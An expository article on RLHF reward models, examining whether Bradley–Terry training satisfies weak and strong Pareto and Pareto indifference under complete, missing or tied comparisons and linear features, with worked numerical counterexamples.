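# Pareto Principles over Preferences and over Well-Being in Rewards Learned from Human Feedback

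## How human feedback becomes a reward, and what the Pareto principles require

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on people's judgements of the models' answers. People compare answers to the same prompt, and a second model learns to predict which answer they will choose. The developer then trains the language model to give answers that the second model scores highly. When people disagree, their judgements have to be combined into one set of scores, so the method also works as a kind of vote.

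A Pareto principle, named after the Italian economist Vilfredo Pareto, is one of the mildest conditions that economists and philosophers place on votes and other collective choices. In its simplest form, it requires that one option rank above another if it is better for everyone. "Better for a person" means that the person prefers the option in a preference-based Pareto principle, and that the option makes the person's life go better in a well-being-based one.

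### From comparisons to scores

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes in detail how OpenAI turned the language model GPT-3 into InstructGPT, a model that follows instructions. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who first wrote sample answers for GPT-3 to imitate. The contractors then ranked between four and nine responses, or possible answers, to a single prompt. A person whose comparisons serve as training data is called an annotator. A ranking of nine responses contains 36 pairwise comparisons, and each yields a label recording which of the two responses ranked higher.

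The researchers fitted a reward model to the labels. This is a function that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single score. Finally, they trained the language model to produce higher-scoring responses, with a penalty for straying far from the starting model. The trained model is called a policy when viewed as a probability distribution over responses to each prompt. Annotators never see most of what the policy will write, so the reward model scores responses in their place. Lambert reports in *Lecture 8* of his RLHF course that almost everyone in the field trains on pairwise comparisons, though companies also gather them in other ways, such as by showing ChatGPT users two answers side by side.

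The usual link between labels and scores is a statistical model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Write r(a) for the score of response a. The chance that a beats b is then

P(a beats b) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(a) − r(b)))).

Only the gap between the scores matters, so adding 10 to every score changes nothing. Equal scores give each response an even chance. A gap of 1 in favour of a gives

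1 / (1 + e^(−1)) = 1 / 1.368 ≈ 0.73,

or 73 wins in 100 comparisons. To fit the scores, developers minimise the Bradley–Terry loss, which for one label is log(1 + e^(−(r(winner) − r(loser)))), summed over all labels. With a gap of 1, a label that agrees with the scores adds 0.31 to the sum and a label that goes against them adds 1.31.

A common justification for the formula is that each annotator chooses according to a latent utility, an unobserved number for each response plus some random error. This utility measures how strongly the annotator prefers a response, and the model assumes no link between it and how well the annotator's life goes.

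The 73 per cent could arise in two ways. Every annotator might lean slightly towards a and pick it about three times in four, or 73 annotators in 100 might be sure that a is better and the other 27 just as sure that b is. The pooled labels and the fitted gap would look the same in both cases. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that standard training treats conflicting labels as noise around a shared judgement; if the annotators really disagree, the same calculation becomes a way of aggregating their preferences. A Pareto principle applies in the first case, because everyone leans towards a, but requires nothing in the second, because 27 annotators in 100 prefer b.

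### What the principles require of a ranking

Scores put responses in order. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, read a ranking off the rewards, highest first, and then tested it against conditions from social choice theory, the study of how to combine many people's judgements into one. Over preferences, the Pareto principles are these:

- *Weak Pareto*: if everyone strictly prefers a to b, a must rank above b.
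- *Strong Pareto*: if everyone finds a at least as good as b, and at least one person strictly prefers a, a must rank above b.
- *Pareto indifference*: if everyone is indifferent between a and b, the two must rank equal.

Weak Pareto is one of the conditions in Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) defines it the same way. Many AI papers call it "Pareto optimality" or "unanimity". Strong Pareto implies weak Pareto, because if everyone strictly prefers a, then nobody finds a worse and somebody finds it better.

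Suppose Ana and Ben rank four answers to the question of how to get red wine out of a wool jumper. Ana likes a warning against hot water. Ben already knows to avoid hot water and does not care whether the warning is there.

| Response | Ana's rank | Ben's rank |
|---|---|---|
| a: use cold water, with a warning about heat | 1 | 1 |
| b: use cold water, no warning | 2 | 1 |
| c: same as b, in other words | 2 | 1 |
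| d: use hot water | 3 | 2 |

Ana and Ben both prefer a to d, so weak and strong Pareto each rank a above d. Ana prefers a to b and Ben is indifferent, so strong Pareto ranks a above b. Weak Pareto requires no particular order here, because Ben has no strict preference. Ana and Ben are both indifferent between b and c, so Pareto indifference requires a tie. If Ben had found the warning irritating, none of the three principles would determine the order of a and b.

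The example depends on Ben's indifference, which many data sets cannot record. Lambert describes an eight-point scale from Anthropic's early work that forces annotators to lean one way, and a public evaluation site where voters can declare a tie. Ge and colleagues have their annotators rank without ties, and Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, also use strict comparisons. Without ties, anyone who finds *a* at least as good as *b* strictly prefers it, so strong Pareto requires no more than weak Pareto, and Pareto indifference never applies. This helps explain why both papers state only the weak principle.

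Weak Pareto seems hard to object to. Arrow thought one could dispute it only on a philosophy of "systematically denying people whatever they want". Each person compares a and b only for herself, so the principle doesn't require weighing one person's gain against another's loss, which Arrow considered meaningless. According to Ge and colleagues, every standard voting method satisfies weak Pareto in the classical setting, but they proved that rewards trained with the usual loss function can violate it.

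Engineers also use the term "Pareto frontier", which is distinct from the Pareto principles. A developer who wants a model to be both helpful and harmless may plot candidate models by their scores on the two objectives. The Pareto frontier is the set of candidates for which no other candidate scores higher on one objective without scoring lower on the other. It leaves open which of them to choose. Weak Pareto, strong Pareto and Pareto indifference are conditions on a ranking. When people agree about a pair of options in the way a condition specifies, the ranking must agree with them.

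### Kinds of preference, and what well-being is

The word "prefers" can have several meanings. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, distinguished AI that follows a person's instructions or intentions from AI that follows her revealed preferences, ideal preferences, interests or values. A revealed preference is what an observer infers from her behavior, such as the links she clicks. *Position* (2024), a paper on alignment between people and AI, summarizes an ideal or informed preference as what she would want if she were rational and informed. A stated preference is the answer she gives when someone asks her to choose.

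Annotators' labels are stated preferences. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, classify direct comparisons that way, and Ouyang and colleagues write that their procedure aligns GPT-3 to the stated preferences of a specific group. That description is a little too strong, because Ouyang and colleagues paid annotators to follow written instructions and work out what the author of the prompt had wanted, so a label may record a guess about somebody else's preference. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists time pressure and cultural context among the influences on labels, and gives the example of an annotator who rewards a confident but wrong answer. Users' clicks are at least their own choices in a real situation, but a person may click on a link without benefiting from it, as *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) observes,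 and without the click reflecting what she values.

Well-being is a different notion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* defines it, in the philosophical sense, as what is ultimately good for a person, as distinct from what is morally good or useful only as a means. Philosophers usually sort accounts of it into three families, following a taxonomy that Derek Parfit gave in 1984. *Philosophical Taxonomies of Well Being* describes this taxonomy as now standard but argues against it. Hedonists hold that well-being consists in the greatest balance of pleasure over pain. Desire theorists hold that a life goes well for someone to the extent that it fulfils her desires. Objective list theorists hold that certain things, such as friendship, are good for a person whether or not she wants them.

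The Pareto principles can also be stated in terms of each person's well-being instead of her preferences. Weak Pareto requires that a rank above b if everyone's well-being is higher with a than with b. Strong Pareto requires the same if nobody's well-being is lower with a and at least one person's is higher. Pareto indifference requires a tie if everyone is equally well off with either. These are conditions on a social welfare function, a rule that combines everyone's well-being into one ranking of outcomes.

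Some economists build Pareto indifference into strong Pareto. The first part of the condition in *A Class of Practical and Acceptable Social Welfare Orderings* (2025) requires that a rank at least as high as b whenever nobody is worse off with a. If everyone is equally well off with both, each must rank at least as high as the other, so they tie. The strong Pareto condition in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026), which concerns preferences over lotteries, also implies Pareto indifference.

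The preference and well-being readings are guaranteed to agree only if a person's well-being consists in satisfying her preferences. In that case, "everyone prefers a" and "a is better for everyone" describe the same fact. Under hedonism or an objective list theory, whether the readings agree depends on how well people judge what is good for them. A group whose members all misjudge in the same way would unanimously prefer a response that is worse for each of them.

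A desire theorist can't read well-being directly off the labels either. In Parfit's wording, what is best for someone is what would best fulfil her desires throughout her life, whereas a label records one choice between two texts on one occasion. People also have preferences about how others behave, and it is far from clear that satisfying those makes their own lives go better. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues warn that an aggregate of people's expressed preferences may fail to track welfare. Labels can still be evidence about well-being, but the quality of that evidence is an empirical question.

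### Whose unanimity counts

"Everyone" has no fixed meaning in RLHF. The labels come from annotators, who in the InstructGPT project were mostly English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia. Ouyang and colleagues add that their own preferences influenced the training through the instructions they wrote, and those of OpenAI's customers through the prompts they sent. A customer may want a model that keeps people on a platform for as long as possible, even if those people may not want that. "Everyone" could also include people who never use the model but are affected by its answers. Ouyang and colleagues think it impossible to train a system that matches everyone's preferences at once. A Pareto principle requires much less, since it applies only where nobody's preferences or interests conflict with the choice.

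Such agreement is hard to observe even among annotators. To save money, Ouyang and colleagues had only one contractor label most comparisons. Where annotators did judge the same pairs, two of them agreed about 73 per cent of the time. If all pairs were equally contentious and annotators judged independently, that rate would mean each annotator had about an 84 per cent chance of choosing the more popular response. Ten annotators would then all agree on about 17 pairs in 100, and forty on roughly one pair in 1,100. These figures are probably too low, because real pairs differ and people agree far more often when one response is plainly bad. Still, agreement on a comparison becomes less likely as the number of raters grows, as Hollender and Kraiczy also note.

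They consider the principle more realistic when the "voters" are a few written criteria, such as helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. If one response does better than another on all three, it should get the higher reward. The mathematics stays the same, but the principle now concerns agreement among criteria, which is neither a preference that people share nor a benefit to each of them.

Sparse labels also affect what a definition of unanimity can achieve. Hollender and Kraiczy's condition covers the pairs on which the recorded comparisons of all voters agree. If a different annotator has judged each pair, no pair qualifies and any reward model satisfies the condition. Dai and Fleisig (2024), in *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF*, instead define unanimity over a whole population, including people nobody has asked, and over responses nobody has compared. They allow for a margin, so very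 slight preferences need not count. Their condition is more useful for a model with many users, but a developer can check it only by predicting what people would prefer.

InstructGPT offers some evidence on how well reward models predict the choices of people they weren't trained on. Ouyang and colleagues split their annotators into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The models predicted the remaining group's choices with 69.6 per cent accuracy, compared with 72.4 per cent for the annotators they were trained on. The drop is small, but all the annotators were hired through the same process and worked under the same instructions, so the experiment is weak evidence about the preferences of users at large.

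The choice of group also changes what each principle requires. If everyone affected strictly prefers a to b, and the annotators are among them, then the annotators strictly prefer a to b too. A ranking that satisfies weak Pareto for the annotators therefore satisfies it for the larger group, though it may also rank options in an order that the annotators agree on and outsiders reject. Pareto indifference for the annotators, however, can conflict with strong Pareto for the larger group. Suppose every annotator likes two answers equally, but one gives away a stranger's home address. Pareto indifference for the annotators requires a tie. If the group includes the stranger, who prefers the answer without the address, and nobody in it prefers the other, strong Pareto requires the answer without the address to rank higher.

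## When every response gets its own score

A reward model computes scores from the text of each response, so adjusting one score usually shifts others. Suppose for now that the developer can instead choose each response's score freely, and that the data are complete and balanced, meaning that every annotator compares every pair of responses to a prompt equally often. Minimising the Bradley–Terry loss then ranks the responses in the same order as the Borda count, an eighteenth-century voting rule that satisfies weak Pareto, strong Pareto and Pareto indifference.

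### Bradley–Terry training as a Borda count

The rule is the Borda count, named after Jean-Charles de Borda. Let p(a, b) be the share of comparisons between a and b that a wins, so that p(a, b) + p(b, a) = 1. The Borda score of a is the average of p(a, b) over all its rivals b, which is the chance that a random annotator picks a over a random rival.

In the Bradley–Terry formula, a beats b with probability σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)) is the logistic function. At the scores that minimise the loss, the derivative with respect to each score is zero. For r(a), this gives

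sum over rivals b of σ(r(a) − r(b)) = sum over rivals b of p(a, b).

The left side adds up the wins the model predicts for a, and the right side adds up its wins in the data. Training therefore matches each response's total wins but can still get individual match-ups wrong.

Now add 1/2 to both sides, as if each response had also tied with itself. Because σ(0) = 1/2, the left side becomes f(r(a)), where

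f(t) = sum over all responses c of σ(t − r(c)).

With m responses, the right side becomes 1/2 + (m − 1) × Borda(a). The function f is the same for every response, and it is strictly increasing because σ is. So the rewards rank the responses in the same order as their Borda scores, including ties. Halpern and colleagues trace the matching of wins to a 1929 paper on tournaments by Ernst Zermelo. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved the result for RLHF in *Distributional Preference Learning*.

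The proof assumes that some finite set of scores minimises the loss. If everyone prefers a to all its rivals, no finite set does, because raising r(a) always lowers the loss a little more. Noothigattu, Peters and Procaccia (2020) show in *Axioms for Learning from Pairwise Comparisons* that, with complete data, a finite minimum exists exactly when the responses cannot be split into two groups such that every response in the first wins every comparison with every response in the second. Unanimity can produce such a split, so a result about Pareto principles has to cover this case. Siththaranjan and colleagues add a small penalty of (λ/2) × r(a)² for each response, which guarantees a finite minimum. The penalty replaces f(t) with f(t) + λt, which is also strictly increasing, so the scores still follow the Borda order.

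### From Borda scores to the Pareto principles

A tie counts as half a win for each side. If an annotator's preferences are transitive and she finds a at least as good as b, then she gives a at least as many total wins as b, and at least one more if she strictly prefers a. Against any third response c, a does at least as well as b. If she prefers b to c, she also prefers a to c, so both get a full win. If she is indifferent between b and c, she finds a at least as good as c, so a gets at least the half win that b gets. If she prefers c to b, then b gets nothing, and a can't get less. When a and b are compared directly, each gets half a win if she is indifferent, and a gets the full win if she strictly prefers it.

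Borda scores averaged over annotators satisfy weak Pareto, strong Pareto and Pareto indifference. If every annotator finds response a at least as good as response b, and a share k of them strictly prefer a, then a's average score is higher by at least k/(m − 1). This difference is positive whenever k > 0, which gives strong Pareto, and weak Pareto is the case k = 1. If every annotator is indifferent between a and b, each gives them the same number of wins, so their scores are equal and Pareto indifference holds.

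The argument depends on transitivity. Suppose every annotator prefers a to b, b to both c and d, and both c and d to a. Then a wins one of its three match-ups and b wins two, so b ranks higher even though every annotator prefers a to b.

Many developers replace conflicting labels with the majority's choice before fitting. According to Halpern and colleagues, the scores then follow the Copeland rule, which counts how many rivals a response defeats by majority. Weak Pareto still holds. If everyone prefers a to b, then any majority that prefers b to c also prefers a to c, so a defeats b and every response that b defeats.

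The Borda count protects unanimous preferences but not majority ones. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with five people and three colours. Two rank the colours red, green, blue, and the other three rank them blue, red, green.

| Colour | Wins against the other two colours | Borda score | Fitted Bradley–Terry score |
|---|---|---|---|
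| Red | 2 against blue, 5 against green | 0.7 | 0.31 |
| Blue | 3 against red, 3 against green | 0.6 | 0 |
| Green | 0 against red, 2 against blue | 0.2 | −1.24 |

All five people prefer red to green, and red scores higher. Blue is the favourite of three people, yet it scores second to red. The fitted scores predict that red beats blue 58 per cent of the time and green 82 per cent of the time. The true figures are 40 and 100 per cent, so the two errors cancel and red's total is right.

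Without green, blue would beat red by three votes to two and score about 0.41 higher. Adding green, which nobody likes as much as red, puts red on top. Maura-Rivero and colleagues regard this as a defect and propose a different voting rule. Halpern and colleagues describe the same tendency more neutrally, saying that Borda favours responses that most people find acceptable over ones that divide them. They also point out that a language model often produces many near-copies of one answer, and that each copy counts as another rival, so the number of copies can affect how other responses rank. But no number of copies can overturn a unanimous preference.

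Bradley–Terry fitting conflicts with majorities fairly often. Noothigattu and colleagues sampled random win rates for three responses and kept only the cases in which pairwise majorities formed a complete ranking. The fitted scores gave a different ranking in 16.6 per cent of those cases.

Unanimous labels also don't guarantee that people's actual preferences are unanimous. As Siththaranjan and colleagues note, the Borda count can give annotators a reason to misreport. Suppose the three people who like blue best try to lower red's score by claiming to prefer green to red. Blue then has six wins, green five and red four. Blue comes first, as they hoped, but green ranks above red even though all five people actually prefer red to green. If only two of them had lied, blue would still have won and red would have stayed above green.

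### Noisy choices and hidden context

Even honest annotators are inconsistent. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how chatbots should use what they remember about a user, participants judged some pairs of responses twice. They preferred the same response both times in 68.0 per cent of 75 comparisons. They did so 73.9 per cent of the time when they had first called one response much better, and 58.6 per cent when they had first called it slightly better. Someone who picks her preferred response four times in five, independently each time, would also repeat her choice 68 per cent of the time.

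Fortunately, the Pareto results also hold for latent utilities. Suppose annotator i has latent utility uᵢ(a) for response a and picks a over b with probability σ(uᵢ(a) − uᵢ(b)). If uᵢ(a) is at least as high as uᵢ(b), then for any third response c,

σ(uᵢ(a) − uᵢ(c)) ≥ σ(uᵢ(b) − uᵢ(c)),

because the logistic function is increasing. In the direct comparison, a wins at least half the time. If this is true of every annotator, a's Borda score is at least as high as b's, and it is strictly higher if even one annotator has a strictly higher utility for a. If everyone's utilities for a and b are equal, so are the Borda scores. The data need no rule for ties here, because an indifferent annotator picks each response half the time.

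The proof uses only the fact that the curve rises, so the result holds even if some annotators are noisier than others. The pooled choices don't have to fit a Bradley–Terry model either, and they generally won't, because an average of several logistic curves is rarely logistic. But the result is about long-run win rates, and in a small sample the order can come out wrong by chance.

Siththaranjan and colleagues treat noise as one kind of "hidden context", meaning anything that affects the labels but isn't an input to the reward model. Other kinds are the annotator's identity and the instructions she followed. They prove that standard training averages over all of these by Borda count. The obvious alternative is to average latent utility. Both averages satisfy the Pareto principles, so they can rank two responses differently only when people disagree about which response is better.

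Such disagreements can matter a great deal. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on applying to college, most of whose users come from high-income families. The chatbot can either mention or leave out the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Suppose that mentioning it lowers utility by one unit for each of the 80 per cent of users with high incomes and raises it by 20 for each of the others. Average utility then rises by 3.2 units. But high-income users reject the answer that mentions the grant about 73 per cent of the time, so it loses nearly three in five comparisons overall and training ranks it lower. The Pareto principles don't favour either answer, because some users prefer one and some prefer the other.

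Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always recover the order of average utilities from such comparisons, no matter how many there are. In *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, Aiyer and Shao (2026) studied the case where each person judges the same pair several times. If people choose according to a Bradley–Terry model with a known noise level, the number of repeats needed grows only with the logarithm of 1/Δ, where Δ is the smallest gap in average utility between any two options.

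The hidden context can also be the goal that an annotator had in mind. In one data set from Anthropic, annotators judged half the pairs by helpfulness and the other half by harmlessness. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on it and tested them on jailbreaks, prompts meant to trick a model into a harmful answer. The model trained on both halves scored the harmful answer above the safe one in 25.1 per cent of cases, compared with 3.7 per cent for a model trained on harmlessness alone and 52.4 per cent for one trained on helpfulness alone. The harmful answers were generally more helpful in the narrow sense that they did what the prompt asked. The two goals conflict on such pairs, so no Pareto principle over goals would rule out the harmful answer.

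As a remedy, they trained reward models that output a distribution of scores for each response, and then ranked responses by the 1st percentile of that distribution. In one version this cut the rate from 32.1 to 13.4 per cent with no loss of accuracy in judging helpfulness. But such caution can conflict with weak Pareto. Another version describes each distribution by its mean and standard deviation, assuming a bell curve. Suppose everyone's utility is 0 for b, while for a it is 1 for half the people and 3 for the rest. Everyone is better off with a. But a has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1, which puts the 1st percentile of its bell curve at about −0.33, below b's score of 0.

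### Missing and uneven comparisons

The guarantee can fail if some pairs are missing from the data. Consider four responses and three groups of annotators:

| Share of annotators | Ranking, best first |
|---|---|
| 50% | a, b, d, c |
| 40% | c, a, b, d |
| 10% | c, a, d, b |

Every annotator prefers a to b. With complete data, the Borda scores are 0.83 for a, 0.50 for c, 0.47 for b and 0.20 for d, so a comes first. Suppose instead that the developer collects comparisons only for the pairs a–c, c–d and b–d. Half the annotators prefer a to c, and half prefer c to d, so a, c and d all get equal scores. But 90 per cent prefer b to d, so b scores ln(0.9/0.1) = ln 9 ≈ 2.2 above d, and therefore above a. The model then predicts that 90 per cent of annotators would prefer b to a, although all of them prefer a.

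Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) show in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that the Bradley–Terry loss is, apart from a constant, a weighted sum of the mismatches between actual and predicted win rates, with each pair weighted by how often it appears in the data. If some set of scores reproduces every win rate exactly, the weights make no difference as long as the comparisons link all the responses together. In the example, a and c are even, and so are c and d. A Bradley–Terry model that matches those win rates must also make a and d even, but everyone prefers a to d, so no set of scores can reproduce all the win rates. The fit is then a compromise that depends on which pairs the developer chose to collect.

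Comparing a and b directly would help. In this example, 28 direct comparisons for every 100 of each other pair are just enough to bring a's score level with b's, and any more put a ahead. More generally, Noothigattu and colleagues proved that an extra label for a over b never lowers a's score relative to any other response.

They also looked for a version of the Pareto principle that applies to data with uneven counts. A natural candidate requires a to score at least as high as b whenever the data contain labels for a over b and none for b over a. They rejected it because it can force scores to be equal even when the data strongly favor one response over another. With 100 labels for a over b, one for b over c and one for c over a, all three scores would have to be equal. Bradley–Terry fitting instead puts a about 4.7 above b, with c halfway between.

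Their actual definition requires a to score at least as high as b when a beats b more often than b beats a and, against every other response, a has more wins and fewer losses than b. They proved that maximum likelihood fitting satisfies this condition for any model in which the chance of winning rises strictly with the gap in scores, including the Bradley–Terry model. For the proof, suppose the best fit gave b the higher score. Swapping the two scores would make the data more likely, because the response with more wins and fewer losses would then have the higher score, so the original fit could not have been the best.

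If every annotator has a higher latent utility for a and judges every pair many times, the pooled data will almost certainly meet the definition. The four-response example does not meet it, because a lost half its comparisons with c, while b was never compared with c and so has no losses to it. The colour example narrowly fails to meet it too, because red and green each beat blue twice. The swap still works there, because red did better than green in their direct comparisons and equally well against blue.

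Even if every pair is compared equally often, a response that everyone prefers to another can rank below it when different people judge different pairs. Suppose half the annotators rank the responses a, b, c, d and the other half rank them c, d, a, b, so everyone prefers a to b. If only the second group compares a with c and d, and only the first group compares b with c and d, then a wins one of its three comparisons and b wins two. Assigning annotators at random prevents this in the long run, but not when labels are scarce. With one randomly chosen annotator for each pair, b would rank above a one time in 16 and tie with it one time in four.

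RLHF data typically has one label per comparison, and *ResponseRank* (2025) imitates this by keeping only one of the four labels available for each. A developer can avoid the problem by having one person rank all the responses to a prompt, as OpenAI's contractors did for InstructGPT. If everyone prefers a to b, so does that person, and the Borda scores from her ranking alone will put a above b.

### How many labels it takes to recognise unanimity

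Checking a reward model against weak Pareto requires knowing which preferences are unanimous, and a handful of labels can't establish that. If 90 per cent of people prefer a to b, five randomly chosen annotators will all prefer a about 59 per cent of the time, since 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59. To be 95 per cent confident that fewer than one person in 100 prefers b, a developer would need 299 labels, all for a, and even then a few people might prefer b.

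Noise causes the opposite mistake. If everyone prefers a but picks it only four times in five, five labels will all favour a just 33 per cent of the time, so dissenting labels don't prove that anyone really prefers b. Asking the same people again would help to tell real disagreement from noise. Suppose 10 labels in 100 favour b. Those ten people should choose b again if they really prefer it, but about nine of them should switch to a if everyone prefers a and picks it nine times in ten. Existing data rarely allow such a check. Aiyer and Shao cite a data set from Chatbot Arena, a public site where users vote between two models' answers. It has 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, an average of fewer than three each.

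Strong Pareto is harder still to check, because it can depend on a single person. Suppose 99 people in 100 are indifferent between a and b, and the last one prefers a. If annotators have to choose and the indifferent ones pick at random, a's win rate is

0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 0.5 = 0.505.

Shrinking the margin of error to half a percentage point, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level, takes about 38,000 labels. A test with that many labels would still miss the difference about half the time, and detecting it four times in five would take about 78,000. The difference is much easier to detect if annotators can declare a tie. Of 600 people, about six would choose a, none would choose b and the rest would declare a tie. If people with a preference were evenly split, the chance of all six choosing a would be one in 64.

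Ties are frequent where annotators can record them. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) reports a median tie rate of 11.4 per cent across pairs of models on Chatbot Arena, rising to 21.1 per cent for closely matched pairs. *ResponseRank* reports that 26.32 per cent of the comparisons in MultiPref, a public data set, are ties.

Forcing a choice shrinks the gaps between scores without changing their order. Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024) show in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* that if indifferent annotators choose at random, each response gains half of the would-be ties. When the parameter that controls ties in their model is 2, a moderate value, and the true gap is 1 in favour of response *a*, *a* wins 58 per cent of the time, *b* wins 16 per cent and the rest are ties. Splitting the ties gives *a* 71 per cent of the labels and a fitted gap of 0.90. Since a larger true gap always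 gives a larger fitted gap, the Pareto results are unaffected.

Some developers drop ties instead, as *ResponseRank* does. This is also harmless if every annotator has judged every pair. Suppose everyone finds a at least as good as b. Then for any third response c, anyone who prefers b to c also prefers a to c, and anyone who prefers c to a also prefers c to b. So a still has at least as many wins against c as b does, and no more losses, and the swapping argument still holds.

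Other filters are riskier. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) splits each tie between the two responses but then discards any pair whose votes are exactly even. That can remove a's comparisons with a strong rival while keeping b's, which unbalances the data in the same way as the missing pairs above. *Decoding Alignment* (2025) documents that Anthropic's researchers went further in 2022, leaving out ties and every comparison in which the annotator expressed only the weakest available preference. Suppose everyone slightly prefers a to b and nobody ranks anything between them. This filter deletes every direct comparison of the two. If the annotators have strong views about how both compare with the other responses, the remaining labels treat a and b identically, so they end up tied despite a unanimous preference for a.

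## When scores are computed from shared features

The guarantees so far depend on giving each response its own score, but a real reward model computes all its scores from the same parameters. With shared parameters, minimising the Bradley–Terry loss can rank one response below another even when every annotator prefers the first and the data are complete and balanced.

### The linear model

Developers often build a reward model by removing the final layer of a pretrained language model and adding a new layer that outputs a score. The language model turns a prompt and a response into a long list of numbers, or features, and the new layer takes a weighted sum of them. Many developers train the features along with the weights, but Halpern and colleagues describe fixed features as a special case that is convenient to analyse. With fixed features, the reward is linear. If a response has two features,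 x₁ and x₂, its score is

r = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂,

with the same weights w₁ and w₂ for every response.

Ge and colleagues assume that each annotator also ranks responses by a weighted sum of these features, with her own weights. At least one linear reward then satisfies weak Pareto on every pair, because if everyone prefers a to b, any one annotator's weights rank a above b.

Without that assumption there may be no such reward. Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, give an example with three responses whose only feature has values 0, 1 and 2. A positive weight ranks them 2, 1, 0 and a negative weight ranks them 0, 1, 2. No weight produces the other four orders. If the feature is length and everyone likes the medium answer best, every linear reward violates weak Pareto, whatever loss the developer uses.

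Nasipuri and colleagues show that with d features, a linear reward can produce any ranking of up to d + 1 responses in general position (with two features, this means that no three lie on a line). It can also produce any gaps between their scores, so the restriction doesn't matter here and the Borda result still applies. With two features, a counterexample therefore needs at least four responses or three on a line.

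### A unanimous preference reversed

Ge and colleagues consider a whole family of loss functions. For each annotator who prefers a to b, training adds ℓ(r(b) − r(a)) to the total, where ℓ is some function of how far the losing response is ahead. The Bradley–Terry loss is the case ℓ(x) = log(1 + eˣ). They proved that minimising the total over linear rewards can violate weak Pareto whenever ℓ meets two conditions:

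- Its lowest value, or the limit it approaches, is below ℓ(0), so a tie is not the best possible outcome.
- It is either convex and never decreasing, or strictly convex.

The Bradley–Terry loss meets both conditions. It equals log 2 ≈ 0.69 at a tie and falls towards zero as the preferred response's lead in score grows. Two common alternatives, exponential loss and hinge loss, also meet them. The first condition excludes functions such as max(0, x), for which setting every weight to zero is optimal and gives every response the same score.

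Their counterexample has three responses, a, b and c, and a near-copy of each. The table uses one set of numbers that fits their construction, where ε is a small positive number. Two thirds of the annotators have weights (1, 3) and the rest have weights (−1, 0).

| Response | Features | Utility for two thirds | Utility for one third | Score at weights (0.47, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | (2, 1) | 5 | −2 | 0.94 |
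| a′ | (2 − ε, 1) | 5 − ε | −2 + ε | 0.94 − 0.47ε |
| b | (1, 1) | 4 | −1 | 0.47 |
| b′ | (1 − ε, 1) | 4 − ε | −1 + ε | 0.47 − 0.47ε |
| c | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| c′ | (−ε, ε/2) | ε/2 | ε | −0.47ε |

The larger group ranks the responses a, a′, b, b′, c′, c, and the smaller group ranks them c′, c, b′, b, a′, a. The groups disagree about every pair except c′ and c, where everybody prefers c′.

To find the fitted weights, first set ε to zero, so that each copy coincides with its original. The data then contain four versions of each comparison among a, b and c, plus comparisons between identical responses, which have no effect on the fit. Two thirds of annotators prefer a to b, a to c and b to c. Three responses that don't lie on a line can have any scores, so the predicted wins for each response must match its actual wins, as in the previous section. With c's score at zero, this puts b exactly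 halfway between a and c, and a's score must satisfy

σ(r(a)/2) + σ(r(a)) = 2/3 + 2/3.

The solution is r(a) ≈ 0.94, so r(b) ≈ 0.47. Since a has features (2, 1) and b has features (1, 1), the weights are w₁ ≈ 0.47 and w₂ = 0.

If ε is small but positive, the best weights are still close to (0.47, 0). The score of c′ minus the score of c is −w₁ε + w₂ε/2, or roughly −0.47ε. So c outranks c′, even though everyone prefers c′. The reward model could have had the larger group's own weights, which rank c′ above c.

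The published proof mistakenly assigns weights (1, 1) to the larger group. In this example, c′ would then score −ε/2, so that group would prefer c and the preference for c′ would no longer be unanimous. Nasipuri and colleagues point out this error and note that it can be corrected. Any second weight above 2 gives the intended ranking here, and the theorem still holds because the fit depends only on the rankings.

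Replacing conflicting labels with the majority's choice preserves weak Pareto when every response has its own score. But Ge and colleagues proved that with linear rewards, every rule that uses only the majority's choice on each pair can violate it. Their example has nine responses with four features. Eight of the responses have the value 1 or −1 on one feature and 0 on the others, and the ninth has 1/5 on all four. A majority of five annotators prefers the ninth response to each of the others. The ninth response's score is a fifth of the sum of the weights, so it is at most four fifths of the largest absolute weight. One of the other eight scores exactly the largest absolute weight, so it must outrank the ninth. For each of the eight, Ge and colleagues found five rankings that produce the same majority results and in which all five annotators prefer the ninth response to that one. A rule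 that uses only majority results gives the same ranking in all these cases, so in at least one of them it reverses a unanimous preference.

### How disagreement limits the weights

Hollender and Kraiczy explain the failure by the effect of disagreement on the size of the weights. Suppose two thirds of annotators prefer a to b. If a leads by g, the average loss on this pair is

(2/3) × log(1 + e^(−g)) + (1/3) × log(1 + e^g).

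This loss is lowest at g = log 2 ≈ 0.69. Beyond that, a larger lead raises the loss on the labels of the third who disagree by more than it lowers the loss on the others. For a unanimous pair, a larger lead always lowers the loss. If every direction in the feature space affects some disputed comparison, no weight can grow without limit.

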